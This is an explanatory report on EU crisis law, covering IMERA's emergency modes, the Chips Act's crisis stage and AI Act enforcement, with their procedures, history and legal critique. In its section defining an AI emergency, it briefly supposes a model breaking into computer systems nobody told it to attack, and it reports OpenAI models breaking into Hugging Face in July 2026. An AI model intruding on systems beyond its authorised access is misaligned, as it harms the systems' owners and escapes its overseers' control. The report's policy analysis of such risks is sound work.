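# EU standby crisis powers for the single market, chips and artificial intelligence

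## Why the EU wrote crisis powers in advance, and who can use them

A standby instrument is a law that legislators pass in advance, giving officials special powers they can use only after a defined trigger, such as a shortage, a wave of border closures or the discovery that a product is dangerous. Until then, officials use the law mainly for planning and monitoring. Once the trigger occurs, nobody has to draft or negotiate the powers. Officials still have to decide whether the facts meet the test and which of the listed measures to use, which can also take time.

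Three European Union laws contain powers of roughly this sort that someone might use in an emergency involving artificial intelligence. The *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), or IMERA, has applied since 29 May 2026. It covers crises that block movement or supply in the single market, the area in which goods, services and people can move freely among the 27 member states. It has a vigilance mode for threats and an emergency mode for crises under way. The *Chips Act* (2023) has a crisis stage, during which the European Commission can order certain chip makers to serve health care, energy, defence and other critical sectors first. The Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed in June 2026, would repeal and replace the 2023 law.

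The AI Act fits the pattern more loosely because it is a product-safety law, while the other two laws deal with shortages and blocked trade. Authorities can act on a finding about one model or product without anyone declaring a crisis. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to restrict access to general-purpose AI models (models that can do a wide range of tasks and are built into many companies' products), as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and the loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

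### The closed borders of 2020 and the missing chips

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, member states closed borders to one another and banned exports of protective equipment, sometimes even to their EU neighbours. Single-market rules allow such measures only on narrow grounds, and EU legislators later wrote in IMERA's preamble that the barriers of 2020 were "not always justified". Industries that rely on mobile workers suffered most, especially in border regions. Business groups complained that they could not find out which restrictions applied where, because they had to ask each national administration separately, often in another language, while the rules kept changing.

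The Commission was slow to respond. The preamble attributes a delay of "several weeks" to the EU's lack of contingency plans and to uncertainty about which national authority the Commission should contact. The Commission also had a poor overview of who in Europe could manufacture what. These were administrative failings, and a rehearsed plan and an up-to-date contact list would probably have removed much of the delay without any new power over companies or governments. A good part of IMERA consists of similar administrative measures, such as requiring each government to name a liaison office. The "several weeks" figure calls for some caution because the legislators gave no dates and were justifying the law they were about to pass. They also conceded that the existing single-market rules had played a key role in limiting the damage.

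The chip shortage began at about the same time and lasted until 2022. Pandemic shutdowns closed factories, kept workers at home and delayed shipping. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which evaluates the Chips Act, describes production cuts of more than 30% in the car industry. In 2021 Germany built 34% fewer cars than in 2019, and its output was the lowest since 1975. The comparison with pre-pandemic 2019 probably overstates the effect of the chip shortage, because the pandemic also hurt car production in other ways. The shortage also affected medical equipment, renewable energy installations and defence systems.

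Europe was exposed because most of its chip supply came from elsewhere, mainly East Asia, where EU institutions have no authority. Companies headquartered in the EU accounted for about 9% of world chip production in 2021, while the region made up 20% of the end-user market.

The two shocks called for different remedies. In early 2020, member states' own governments caused much of the trouble, so a law could help by restricting them. IMERA does this by forbidding member states to ban exports of crisis-relevant goods to one another while its emergency mode is active. In the chip shortage, there were too few chips. Ordering a European factory to serve hospitals before carmakers changes who has to wait but adds few or no chips.

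### Why not pass a new law when the crisis comes?

Passing an EU law is slow. Under the ordinary procedure, the Commission drafts a proposal, and then both the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must agree on the same text.

The Chips Act gives a fair idea of how long EU lawmaking takes. The Commission presented its plan on 8 February 2022, about two years into the chip shortage. European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, lists the later steps. The Council settled its position on 1 December 2022 and the Parliament followed on 15 February 2023. Negotiators reached an informal deal on 18 April, both institutions endorsed it in July, and the law entered into force on 21 September 2023. That was 590 days after the Commission presented its plan, and the worst of the shortage had passed by then.

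IMERA took longer. The Commission proposed it in 2022, and Parliament adopted amendments in September 2023 and its final position in April 2024 (European Parliament, 2024). It was signed in October 2024 and began to apply almost 20 months later, more than six years after the border closures that prompted it. Neither law went through as emergency legislation, and the EU has passed urgent laws much faster, so these timelines reflect ordinary lawmaking.

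Writing crisis powers in advance saves time only if the measures can help with the crisis that arrives, so legislators have to guess what the next one will look like. The Chips Act provides powers for one product, semiconductors. IMERA allows for this uncertainty by aiming to cover a wide range of crises, and gives forest fires, earthquakes and large-scale cyberattacks as examples. But it excludes whole categories of goods and services, including medicines, energy, financial services and semiconductors. Several of these have crisis rules elsewhere.

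### Who proposes, who decides and who carries out

For IMERA and the Chips Act, the Commission proposes and carries out, and the Council decides in between. IMERA's emergency mode goes through these steps:

1. A board of member-state representatives, with a Commission official in the chair, gives its opinion on whether the situation meets the legal criteria.
2. The Commission takes that opinion into consideration and, if it sees an emergency, proposes activation to the Council. The Council cannot start the process by itself.
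3. The Council votes. If it agrees, it activates the mode for a fixed period and, where necessary, lists the crisis-relevant goods and services, meaning those essential for responding to the crisis.
4. Only then can the Commission use the stronger measures, and only for items on the Council's list.

The Chips Act follows much the same order, with its own advisory board. In both laws the Council "may" activate the powers, so a government can accept that the criteria are met and still vote no.

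The Council votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government has a veto. The Chips Act specifies this voting rule, and it also applies under IMERA because it is the Council's default when a law specifies no other.

EU laws normally leave decisions of this type to the Commission. The legislators departed from that in IMERA because of the exceptional nature of the two modes and their potentially far-reaching consequences. They gave similar reasons in the Chips Act, with more emphasis on how the measures could affect private companies. These are reasonable grounds for wanting elected governments to take responsibility, but both laws now require a vote among 27 governments when there is least time to hold one. The AI Act has no such vote. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises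 the providers of general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, deal with most finished AI systems.

Parliament is an equal partner in writing these laws, but it has little role when the Council and the Commission use them, and it has no vote on activating the crisis powers under either IMERA or the Chips Act. Under IMERA, Parliament must be informed "as soon as possible" of any Council act that the Commission proposes or the Council adopts. It also has an observer on the board, and its competent committee can invite the Commission to answer questions. Under the Chips Act, the Commission reports to Parliament at least every three months during a crisis stage.

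IMERA leaves national security as the "sole responsibility" of each member state, and neither IMERA nor the Chips Act lets the Commission demand information whose disclosure would harm a country's essential security interests. These limits could restrict the Commission in an emergency that involves AI. A large cyberattack is one of IMERA's examples of a crisis, but national agencies would hold the intelligence about the attacker and run any operation to stop the attack, and they can withhold what they know from the Commission.

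### Implementing acts and the urgent route

Most of these decisions are implementing acts, which are binding measures that apply an existing EU law. The Council adopts one when it activates a mode or a crisis stage. The Commission adopts them far more often, and member states then oversee it through committees under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011).

The stricter form of that check is the examination procedure. The Commission sends a draft to a committee with one delegation from each member state, chaired by a Commission official who has no vote. The committee normally meets at least 14 days after the draft is sent, though the chair can shorten this period in justified cases or collect votes in writing. In a written vote, silence counts as agreement. The committee votes by the same qualified majority as the Council.

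If a qualified majority of the committee is in favour, the Commission must adopt the act. If a qualified majority is against, the Commission cannot adopt it, but it can submit an amended draft within two months or take the original to an appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee then has up to two months to give its opinion. If there is no qualified majority either way, the committee has given no opinion, and the Commission may usually adopt the act. It may not do so if more than half of the member states oppose the draft, or if the act concerns certain sensitive subjects, including the protection of human health or safety. An act to protect people from a dangerous AI product might well fall into this category, in which case a divided committee would be enough to hold it up.

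In urgent cases, the Commission can adopt an act that applies at once, before the committee votes. It must submit the act to the committee within 14 days and repeal it immediately if a qualified majority votes against it. Otherwise the act can stay in force for up to six months, unless the underlying law sets a different period. A hesitant committee can delay an act under the normal procedure or, on sensitive subjects, block it, but under the urgent procedure opponents need 15 governments representing 65% of the population to remove an act already in force.

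The Commission can use this route only where the underlying law provides for it. IMERA does so for some measures, such as compulsory requests for information from companies, but not for others. The route also does not cover the Council's own vote. In a shortage, the Commission could therefore act overnight on some matters, but only after a qualified majority in the Council had voted to activate the emergency mode.

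### What counts as an AI emergency

None of the three laws defines an AI emergency. In this report, the term means a sudden event in which an AI model, its misuse or its loss threatens serious harm within days or weeks. It excludes slower problems, such as job losses or a gradual decline in the quality of news, however serious those may become, because lawmakers have time to deal with them through ordinary legislation.

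A model may cause harm by its own actions, for instance by breaking into computer systems that nobody told it to attack. People may also misuse a model, for example to shut down hospitals or get help making a weapon. Finally, a model that banks, ministries and hospitals depend on may become unavailable overnight because its provider fails or a foreign government cuts off access. Of these three, only the loss of a model looks much like a shortage, the kind of problem that IMERA and the Chips Act address.

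Europe had a mild case of the first kind in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The Commission's new enforcement powers under the AI Act were still days away, as Stan noted in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Whether the break-in threatened harm serious enough to meet the definition is debatable, but how the EU found out is more worrying. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

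## The single-market emergency law: what its text allows

IMERA works at three levels. Contingency planning applies at all times and consists of plans, rehearsals and warnings. Vigilance mode adds closer monitoring of supply chains when a crisis threatens. Emergency mode limits what national governments may do at their borders and gives the Commission several ways to help scarce goods reach the people who need them.

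All of this depends on an actual or threatened crisis, which IMERA defines partly by its effect on trade. The event must be exceptional, unexpected, sudden, and extraordinary in nature and scale. It can be natural or man-made and happen inside or outside the EU. It must also severely harm the single market, or be capable of doing so, and disrupt free movement or supply chains, so a disaster that kills many people but leaves trade and travel intact does not qualify.

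### Planning and warnings

Each member state's liaison office must alert the Commission and the other liaison offices "without undue delay" to any incident that significantly disrupts the single market and its supply chains, or could do so. To judge this, the office considers how many companies the incident affects and how important they are, how long it may last, how much of the market is involved and whether the goods have substitutes. Companies have no duty to report anything. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have triggered an alert, because it did little to disrupt trade.

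The Commission must run a stress test at least once every two years. With the help of IMERA's Board of member-state representatives, it picks a sector and writes a crisis scenario for it. It then assesses how the crisis would affect the movement of goods, services and people, and works out with the participants how to reduce the risks. It must invite liaison staff from all 27 countries and publish a report afterwards. Companies can choose to join. At the minimum pace, and with one sector per test, the Commission would cover five sectors in ten years. It must also organise training and simulations for liaison staff, but the law sets no minimum frequency for either.

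The Commission must also encourage companies to draw up voluntary crisis protocols in advance. These describe the disruption the companies expect, each participant's role and when the plan starts.

Finally, the Commission may adopt a contingency framework, an implementing act with detailed rules on how officials cooperate, exchange information securely and speak to the public during a crisis. It has no deadline for doing so. Even without the framework, the Commission and the governments must keep an inventory of the responsible authorities, with their contact details and roles. The Commission started slowly in 2020 partly because no such list existed.

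### Vigilance mode

Vigilance mode is for a threat that could grow into an internal market emergency within six months. As with emergency mode, the Commission proposes it after consulting the Board, and the Council decides. The Commission and the Council must consider at least how soon the threat might escalate, how many companies it would affect, what it would do to essential goods and services, and which areas it would hit.

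The Council's act must contain an assessment of the likely impact, a list of "goods and services of critical importance" and the measures to take, with reasons for each. It lasts up to six months. The Council can extend it by up to six months at a time, and the law sets no limit on the number of extensions.

Activating this mode takes a vote among the 27 governments, but the powers it grants are modest. National authorities monitor the supply chains of the listed items and the movement of the workers involved in supplying them. Where possible, they compile a confidential inventory of the companies involved, and they ask the most important ones about matters such as stocks, staffing and bottlenecks. Companies can decline to answer. The Commission then reports the combined findings to the Board. Governments can also buy listed items jointly.

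### Emergency mode

Emergency mode is for a crisis that significantly damages the single market and severely disrupts the free movement of goods, services and people. A severe disruption of supply chains can also qualify, but only if member states have reacted to it with differing national measures or are likely to. This condition probably exists because the EU adopted IMERA under treaty powers to protect the single market and free movement, so it has to show that it is keeping national rules from splitting that market.

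In *Internal Market Emergency* (2025), a study of the law's central concept, the Gothenburg EU law lecturer Moberg doubts that the condition will matter much, because it is hard to imagine governments all taking the same measures in response to a disruption on this scale.

Before activating the mode, the Commission and the Council need "concrete and reliable evidence" that the crisis creates at least one obstacle to free movement and that this affects at least one vital sector of society or the economy. If supply chains are disrupted, they must also check whether other goods, services or workers could replace those affected. The law lists nine indicators for them to take into account, including the number of alerts from liaison offices, whether the EU has already activated another crisis mechanism, how many people depend on the disrupted sector and whether companies have failed to find a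 voluntary solution within a reasonable time. The law sets no threshold for any of these indicators, so the decision remains a political judgement.

The Council can activate emergency mode without first activating vigilance mode. The two can run at the same time, even for the same goods. As with vigilance mode, an activation lasts at most six months, and the Council can extend it by up to six months at a time. The Board can present evidence that the emergency is over, but the mode ends early only if the Commission proposes this and the Council agrees. The special measures for companies and supplies end when emergency mode ends.

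### Two decisions before the stronger measures

IMERA requires what its preamble calls "two-tier activation" before the Commission can demand information from companies, speed up product approvals or ask factories to put certain orders first. The Council must first activate emergency mode and adopt its list. The Commission must then adopt an implementing act of its own, naming the listed items that a particular measure covers. According to the preamble, it should do this only if companies cannot solve the problem voluntarily within a reasonable time.

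Suppose floods hit several countries and the Council activates emergency mode with a list that includes water pumps. Governments may no longer ban the export of pumps to one another. To speed up safety approvals for new pumps, the Commission needs a further act that names them. If generators then run short and are not on the list, the Commission must ask the Council to add them before it can speed up their approvals too.

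The list is optional. Without it, the Council can still bring into force the rules on travel and discrimination, but the Commission cannot use the measures that depend on listed items.

It is also unclear how freely ministers could edit the list. Moberg cites another legal scholar, Guido Bellenghi, who notes that the Council normally needs unanimity to change a Commission proposal, but that it is uncertain whether this rule applies to such decisions. If it does, the Commission would largely write the list, and a majority of governments could only accept or reject it.

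### What governments may not do

The firmest rules in IMERA apply to member states. While emergency mode is active, Article 21 forbids them to respond to the emergency by:

- banning the export of crisis-relevant goods or services to other member states, or the transit of crisis-relevant goods;
- restricting other exports or cross-border services in ways that disrupt the supply of crisis-relevant items or make shortages worse;
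- discriminating between people by nationality, or between companies by where they have their headquarters;
- stopping people from returning to the country where they live or hold citizenship;
- banning cross-border trips for urgent family reasons, or to get to work, when they allow the same trips at home;
- blocking the travel of people who make crisis-relevant goods, provide crisis-relevant services or work in civil protection;
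- adopting any measure that has no time limit.

These bans need no further act from the Commission. Governments can still restrict movement in other ways, as long as the restrictions are justified, proportionate and non-discriminatory. After adopting a measure that limits the movement of people across borders, they must send its text, their reasons and any supporting scientific data to the Commission and the other member states. The Commission publishes the information on a website in all official EU languages. Each country also runs a single contact point where businesses and citizens can ask what the rules are, since difficulty finding this out was a major complaint in 2020.

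Enforcement is weaker because IMERA gives the Commission no quick way to strike down a national ban. The Commission can start ordinary infringement proceedings and take the government to court, but these usually take much longer than the emergency lasts.

### What the Commission can ask of companies

The Commission can ask companies for information when crisis-relevant items are in severely short supply or about to be. The request is voluntary at first. If the companies do not answer, or the Commission still lacks enough information, it can adopt an implementing act and send each company an individual decision. The company then has up to 20 working days to supply the information or explain why it cannot. The company can ask once for more time, and the Commission must respond within one working day. A company can also refuse if answering would significantly disrupt its operations, but it must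 give its reasons.

The questions can cover production capacity, stocks, planned output for the next three months and problems in the supply chain. They can also cover factories outside the EU that the company runs or contracts with. For services, the Commission can ask only about disruptions and shortages. It can use the answers to prepare faster product approvals, the sharing of supplies and joint purchases. Article 27 does not mention priority-rated requests among these uses, although officials would seem to need much the same information to make such requests.

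IMERA contains no fine for ignoring such a decision. If a company refuses, citing disruption to its operations, the Commission may not disclose the refusal, so it cannot use publicity as pressure. In practice, the Commission will depend heavily on companies' willingness to cooperate.

#### Faster product approval

Many products have to pass a safety assessment before they go on sale, sometimes by an independent testing body. During a shortage of crisis-relevant goods, the Commission can activate emergency procedures in 16 EU product laws, including those covering machinery, lifts, radio equipment, construction products and personal protective equipment. Two companion laws to IMERA, a regulation and a directive, added these procedures.

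Under these procedures, testing bodies must deal with crisis-relevant goods before other products. If an assessment still takes too long, a national authority can let a product onto its own market without one, provided the product meets the safety requirements. The Commission can extend that permission to the whole EU, and the permission lapses when emergency mode ends. Manufacturers can also rely on national or international standards that protect users equally well. Where no usable European standard exists, the Commission can write a common specification for manufacturers to follow.

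The AI Act is not one of the 16 laws, so the Commission cannot use this route to speed up the assessment of an AI system under that Act.

#### Priority-rated requests

A priority-rated request is the IMERA measure that comes closest to directing a company's production. The Commission asks a company established in the EU to make or supply certain crisis-relevant goods before it fills its other orders. It can do so only as a last resort, when the shortage is severe and persistent and it can show that IMERA's other measures could not solve it. It must also consult the member state where the company is based.

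The company can refuse without giving a reason, and the Commission must state in the request that the company may refuse. If the company accepts, the Commission adopts an implementing act that sets the quantity, the deadline and the customers who benefit. The committee of member states must vote on that act, and IMERA does not allow the urgent procedure for it.

A company has good reasons to accept a request. It gets a fair price that takes account of the business it gives up, and the request takes precedence over its earlier obligations. If it has to break another contract to comply, it is not liable for damages. But this protection covers only contracts under the law of an EU member state. A customer whose contract is under English or New York law could still sue, which may matter a good deal to companies that sell worldwide.

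A company that accepts and then fails to deliver, intentionally or through gross negligence, faces a fine of at most €100,000, or €25,000 for small and medium-sized businesses. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its findings. For a large manufacturer the fine is negligible, and losing the protection against lawsuits would probably cost it more.

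The Commission can send priority-rated requests only for goods, even though the Council can also list services as crisis-relevant. A cloud computing provider, for instance, could not receive a priority-rated request for its computing capacity.

### Sharing supplies and buying together

A member state that runs short of a crisis-relevant item can notify the Commission and say how much it needs. The Commission can then issue non-binding recommendations for other countries to share what they have, and for governments to speed up permits or help factories switch to making the missing product.

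Joint purchasing has more practical force because it leads to contracts. Two or more member states can ask the Commission to buy on their behalf. The Commission can decline if it gives reasons. If it agrees, it invites the other governments to join and negotiates an agreement with them on quantities, prices and delivery. According to the preamble, the Commission can also act as a wholesaler and buy, store, resell or donate supplies. Under a separate procedure, the Commission and national authorities buy together. Candidate countries, Norway, Switzerland and other non-EU neighbours can take part in that procedure.

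In emergency mode, the agreement can bar participants from negotiating separately for the same items, which stops them from bidding against one another. In cases of extreme urgency, the Commission and the supplier can increase a signed contract by up to 100% of its original value.

Joint purchasing covers services as well as goods. It requires a Council list but no second activation by the Commission, and governments can use it in vigilance mode, before shortages become severe. It works only if someone has supplies to sell. If all suppliers are outside the EU and their governments have banned exports, IMERA gives the Commission no power over them.

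### What the law leaves out

None of these measures applies to semiconductors. Article 2 excludes them entirely, because the Chips Act has its own crisis stage. The other exclusions are:

- fuels, electricity and other energy products;
- financial services, including banking, insurance and payments;
- defence-related products;
- medicines and medical devices;
- other medical supplies that are on the EU's list for health emergencies.

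IMERA's rules on free movement still apply to the medical products but not to chips, so its emergency ban on national export restrictions does not protect a shipment of chips between two member states. A company shipping chips would have to rely on the ordinary treaty rules, which governments stretched or ignored in 2020.

The gaps matter because a single crisis can affect both sectors that IMERA covers and sectors that it excludes. For example, a large cyberattack might shut down power grids and payment systems. The Commission could then use IMERA to help countries obtain generators or to keep repair crews moving across borders, but the law would not cover the supply of electricity, payment services or any replacement chips.

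IMERA also does not affect the right to strike. If a strike closes a major port, the Commission cannot use the law to end it, no matter how scarce the goods on the ships are.

### How the law changed between 2022 and 2024

The Commission proposed a stronger law, the Single Market Emergency Instrument, in September 2022. Critics attacked it sharply, as Somssich recalls in *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?* (2025). The most controversial part would have let the Commission instruct companies, without their consent, to prioritise certain orders.

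Under the proposal's articles, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459*, a company would not have had to fill an order if it had a good reason. The Commission would first have invited the company to accept the order. If the company declined, the Commission could have heard its views, weighed whether the order was necessary and, in exceptional circumstances, issued a formal decision. The company would then have had to accept the order or explain within 10 days why this was not possible or appropriate. Valid reasons included a lack of capacity and a serious risk of economic hardship. The Commission could have published the explanation, and fined a company that gave none.

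Legislators removed even that duty. They also took out several powers over member states, which have attracted less attention:

| | 2022 proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance mode | The Commission activates it | The Council activates it |
| List of crisis-relevant items | The Commission adopts it after activation | The Council adopts it, together with activation |
| Stockpiles | The Commission can set targets for each country and, in exceptional cases, order one to build up its reserves | No such power |
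| New national restrictions | Governments send in drafts and normally wait 10 days; the Commission can order them to drop or repeal a measure | Governments send in restrictions on the movement of people after adopting them |
| Questions to companies | Fine of up to €200,000 for failing to answer on time or giving false information | Answer or explain; no fine |
| Priority for certain orders | Accept, or explain within 10 days | Free to refuse without a reason |
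| Breaking a promise to prioritise | Fine of up to 1% of annual turnover | Fine of up to €100,000 |

For a company with annual sales of €10 billion, the maximum fine for breaking a promise to prioritise fell from €100 million to €100,000.

The change to national restrictions may matter more in a real crisis. Under the proposal, the Commission could have ordered a government to repeal an unlawful border measure within 30 days of learning about it. The final law lacks this power, which was the quickest way to make governments comply. It also forbids fewer restrictions. For example, the proposal would have ruled out bans on freight transport and blocks on passenger transport unless the nature of the crisis required them, but Article 21 of the final law contains neither rule.

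The new rule on lists is harder to judge. The Council adopts the list when it activates the mode, so the Commission can start work on the listed items immediately. But officials rarely know at the start of a crisis what will be scarce weeks later, and every later addition needs another Council decision. Under the proposal, the Commission could have updated the list itself, using the urgent route if necessary.

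### What legal scholars have criticised

Few scholars have written about IMERA so far, and their criticisms pull in different directions.

Moberg reports Somssich's concern that legislators focused too much on COVID-19, which could make the law less useful as a general tool. Somssich accepts that the law seems suited at least to the problems of the pandemic. It is still unclear whether it is flexible enough for other kinds of crisis, or whether detailed common rules will restrict what the institutions can do.

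The legislators wanted the law to cover a wide range of crises, and its trigger is broad, but its measures are much narrower. Most of the restrictions it bans are ones that governments imposed in 2020, and most of its supply measures are based on the assumption that factories need to make more of some physical product.

Moberg also finds it hard to think of an internal market emergency that governments did not cause through their own reactions. One possible example is the 2010 volcanic eruption in Iceland, which grounded flights across Europe, though the immediate cause of the disruption would have been the authorities' decisions to close airspace. A better example may be the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021.

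A second criticism is that IMERA defines "crisis", "vigilance mode" and "emergency mode" but never "internal market emergency", even though the definition of vigilance mode relies on that term. Readers have to piece its meaning together from several articles. Bellenghi thinks the definition of emergency mode supplies the meaning, but Moberg disagrees. Moberg expects the confusion could lead governments to go to court, and warns that a blurred line between crisis and emergency could make officials use emergency powers more often.

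Somssich describes the Commission's powers after activation as very important, and Moberg calls them quite far-reaching. Moberg worries most about the balance between the EU and its members. EU treaties let governments restrict trade and travel to protect public health or security. When the Council activates emergency mode, it narrows those exceptions for all governments, including those that voted against activation. EU law would prevail even over a state of emergency under a national constitution. An outvoted government could therefore lose some of its options during a disaster at home.

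Moberg also gives the main counterarguments. At least 15 governments have to vote to limit their own powers, which is very different from a president declaring an emergency alone. The law lists the available powers, so officials cannot invent new ones, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the Council's decision. These points strongly counter the fear that the Commission will abuse the law, since it can do little without the Council's vote and list, but they do less to reassure a government that was outvoted.

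Moberg also raises the opposite worry, that a possible loophole makes IMERA too weak. Article 21 forbids certain restrictions when governments are "responding to an internal market emergency". A government could argue that it closed its border in response to a virus, and that border closures then caused the internal market emergency. If courts accepted this argument, Article 21 would lose most of its meaning and the law would be "toothless". Moberg considers this outcome fairly unlikely because the preamble makes the legislators' purpose clear.

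Even without the loophole, there is a simpler case for calling the law weak. Under IMERA, companies must reply to questions but face no fine if they don't, and they have no other obligations unless they agree to them. The Commission can recommend that governments share supplies but cannot make them do so. The final text gives little reason for the worry in 2022 that Brussels would command factories.

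### Preparation since 29 May 2026

Some deadlines were already due when the law began to apply. By 29 May 2026, the Commission and the member states had to have digital tools for exchanging information securely and a website where people and businesses can find and submit the forms they need in a crisis. They could use suitable existing systems. The legislators wanted to avoid having officials build these systems during an emergency.

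Member states also had to name the responsible offices. The Luxembourg government's *Exposé des motifs* (2026), the explanatory note to its draft rules, gives all three roles to the economy ministry, which represents the country on the Board, serves as the liaison office and runs the public contact point. This is sensible for a small country, though it would give one ministry a lot of work in an emergency.

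The Board must meet at least three times a year. Its first formal meeting was due on 4 June, within a week of the law's start, and the topics included the effects of the situation in the Middle East on supply chains, as Paulic reported in *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force* (2026). This topic shows the limits of the law, since IMERA excludes oil and gas, the region's most important exports.

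The Commission has until the end of May 2028 to carry out the first stress test, if the two-year period for doing so runs from the law's date of application. It may adopt the contingency framework at any time but does not have to. Its first general evaluation of the law is due by 29 November 2029.

Neither mode could have been active before 29 May, and both Paulic and The Brussels Times, in *New EU law tackling supply chain shocks enters into force* (2026), described contingency planning as the default. Their reports date from the law's first days, so they do not establish whether the digital tools were ready on time, what the Board decided in June, or whether the Commission has since adopted a contingency framework, run a stress test or asked the Council to activate either mode. Any activation would be formally documented, because the Council would have to adopt an act stating how long the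 mode lasts, and the Commission would have to give Parliament and the Council an evaluation within four months of the mode's end.

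## The Chips Act's crisis stage: what its text allows

Articles 19 to 27 of the Chips Act contain the European Union's rules for a chip shortage. Within their narrow field, they give the Commission more power than IMERA does. The Commission can fine companies that ignore its questions, and some chipmakers cannot refuse its orders.

The Chips Act has no equivalent of vigilance mode. Until the Council activates the crisis stage, the Commission and national governments can monitor developments, meet and ask companies questions, but they cannot use these articles to force a company to answer or to change its production.

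### Watching the supply chain

The Commission maps the EU's chip sector with the help of the European Semiconductor Board. A Commission official chairs the board, and each member state has one vote. The map should show which essential products and infrastructure depend on chips, which industries use them, where the EU relies on foreign suppliers and where the bottlenecks are. The Commission works mainly from public and commercially available data. It can ask companies to fill gaps in the data, but they do not have to respond.

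The Commission uses this map to draw up a list of early-warning indicators, which it must review at least every two years. The preamble suggests unusual increases in delivery times, price surges, export restrictions, accidents, and the closure or takeover of important companies. The Act sets no thresholds and no indicator triggers anything automatically, so someone has to judge whether the figures are bad enough.

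Governments do part of the monitoring. Each identifies the "key market actors" on its territory, meaning the companies that matter most to chip supply, and reports major events that could interrupt their work. It also gives the Commission a contact list of chip companies. Here too, companies answer voluntarily. A chipmaker that expects to lose its only supplier of a specialised gas has no duty under these articles to tell anyone.

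### The alert and the extraordinary meeting

A national authority must alert the Commission "without undue delay" when it learns of a risk of serious disruption to chip supply. The Commission can also act on its own indicators or on a warning from a foreign partner. In each case, the Commission must call an extraordinary meeting of the Semiconductor Board. The Act gives no deadline in days for the alert or the meeting.

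At the meeting, the Commission and the governments discuss how severe the disruption is and whether to start the procedure for the crisis stage. They also consider whether member states should buy chips jointly as a precaution, which they would do themselves under ordinary procurement rules. Meanwhile, the Commission must consult the foreign countries concerned and ask national authorities how well prepared the key companies are. Since most of Europe's chips come from abroad, the talks with foreign governments may well matter most at this point.

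### What counts as a semiconductor crisis

An alert requires only a risk. The crisis stage requires an actual shortage, and Article 23 sets two conditions that the Commission and the Council must both find to be met:

- Serious disruptions in the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade in chips within the EU, are causing significant shortages of chips or of the materials and intermediate products needed to make them.
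- The shortages prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products that critical sectors use, to an extent that would seriously harm how those sectors function.

Annex IV lists 13 critical sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, food, defence and security.

Car manufacturing is not on the Act's list of critical sectors, despite carmakers' losses in the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. Transport is on the list, so a lack of chips for trains or ambulances could count, but idle car plants alone would probably not justify activating the crisis stage. The shortage's harm to medical equipment and defence systems might have given the Council better grounds.

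Under the first condition, a factory fire or a foreign export ban is clearly a disruption. But if chips run short only because demand has grown faster than supply, governments could argue about whether there has been a disruption.

The second condition lets the Council act before a shortage harms a critical sector, for example before hospitals close wards, but the shortage itself must already exist.

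### The Council's decision and the 12-month limit

If the Commission finds "concrete and reliable evidence" that both conditions are met, it may, after consulting the Semiconductor Board, propose that the Council activate the crisis stage. It must weigh the possible damage from activation as well as the benefits, including the effect on Europe's chip industry. The Council then decides by qualified majority.

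The first activation can last up to 12 months, twice as long as under IMERA. The Council can extend the crisis stage or end it early if the Commission proposes it. Each extension must have a fixed length, but the Act limits neither the length of extensions nor their number.

All three emergency tools stop applying as soon as the crisis stage ends. This could be a problem for chip orders, because chips take weeks or months to make. If the Council lets the crisis stage expire before a factory has delivered an order, the factory no longer has to put that order first.

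Activation is simpler than under IMERA in that the Council does not have to adopt a list of products. The Act already defines crisis-relevant products as the chips, intermediate products and materials that the crisis affects and that critical sectors need for crucial functions. The Commission must still limit priority-rated orders and common purchasing to the critical sectors in trouble, after consulting the Semiconductor Board.

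The crisis stage does little to restrain national governments. They must tell the Semiconductor Board about their measures on chips and coordinate them there, but the crisis-stage articles have no equivalent of IMERA's ban on stopping exports to other member states. The Board can advise the Commission on restricting chip exports from the EU, but the Commission would need a separate 2015 regulation on exports to impose such restrictions.

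### Compulsory questions

The first tool, in Article 25, lets the Commission require any company in the chip supply chain to say what it can produce, how much, and what is currently going wrong. The preamble is more specific, listing stocks, delivery times, expected output for the next three months, and the reasons a factory is not running at full capacity. The questions can also cover plants outside the EU that a European company runs, contracts with or buys from.

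The Commission writes the questions in cooperation with the Semiconductor Board and sets the deadline itself. It can fine a company that deliberately or through gross negligence gives false or incomplete answers, or that misses the deadline without sufficient reason. The maximum fine is €300,000, a small sum for a large chipmaker, or €50,000 for a small or medium-sized business. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 14 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

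These requests go only to companies in the supply chain. As EU chip law uses the term, that means companies that make chips, from raw materials to packaging, but not those that build chips into ventilators or signalling equipment. The Commission can therefore find out how many chips a factory makes, but it has to rely on goodwill to learn how many a ventilator maker needs, unless that company asks for a priority-rated order and has to support its case with evidence.

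If a foreign government demands similar information from a chip company in the EU, the company must tell the Commission, which can then ask for the same data. A company that fails to tell the Commission can be fined up to €150,000.

### Priority-rated orders: who has to obey

A priority-rated order obliges a company to accept an order for crisis-relevant products and fill it before its other work. The obligation overrides the company's contracts and its duties under public law. The Commission can impose it on three groups of companies.

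The main group consists of factories with a special EU status. An *integrated production facility* makes products for its owner's business, while an *open EU foundry* makes chips for other companies. Both have to be "first-of-a-kind", meaning they bring to the EU a manufacturing process or product that is not yet substantially present there. Applying for the status is voluntary, and the Commission has six months from a complete application to decide. The status lasts for the expected lifetime of the project. Applicants must also give an assurance that no foreign government can impose obligations that would stop them from filling an EU order.

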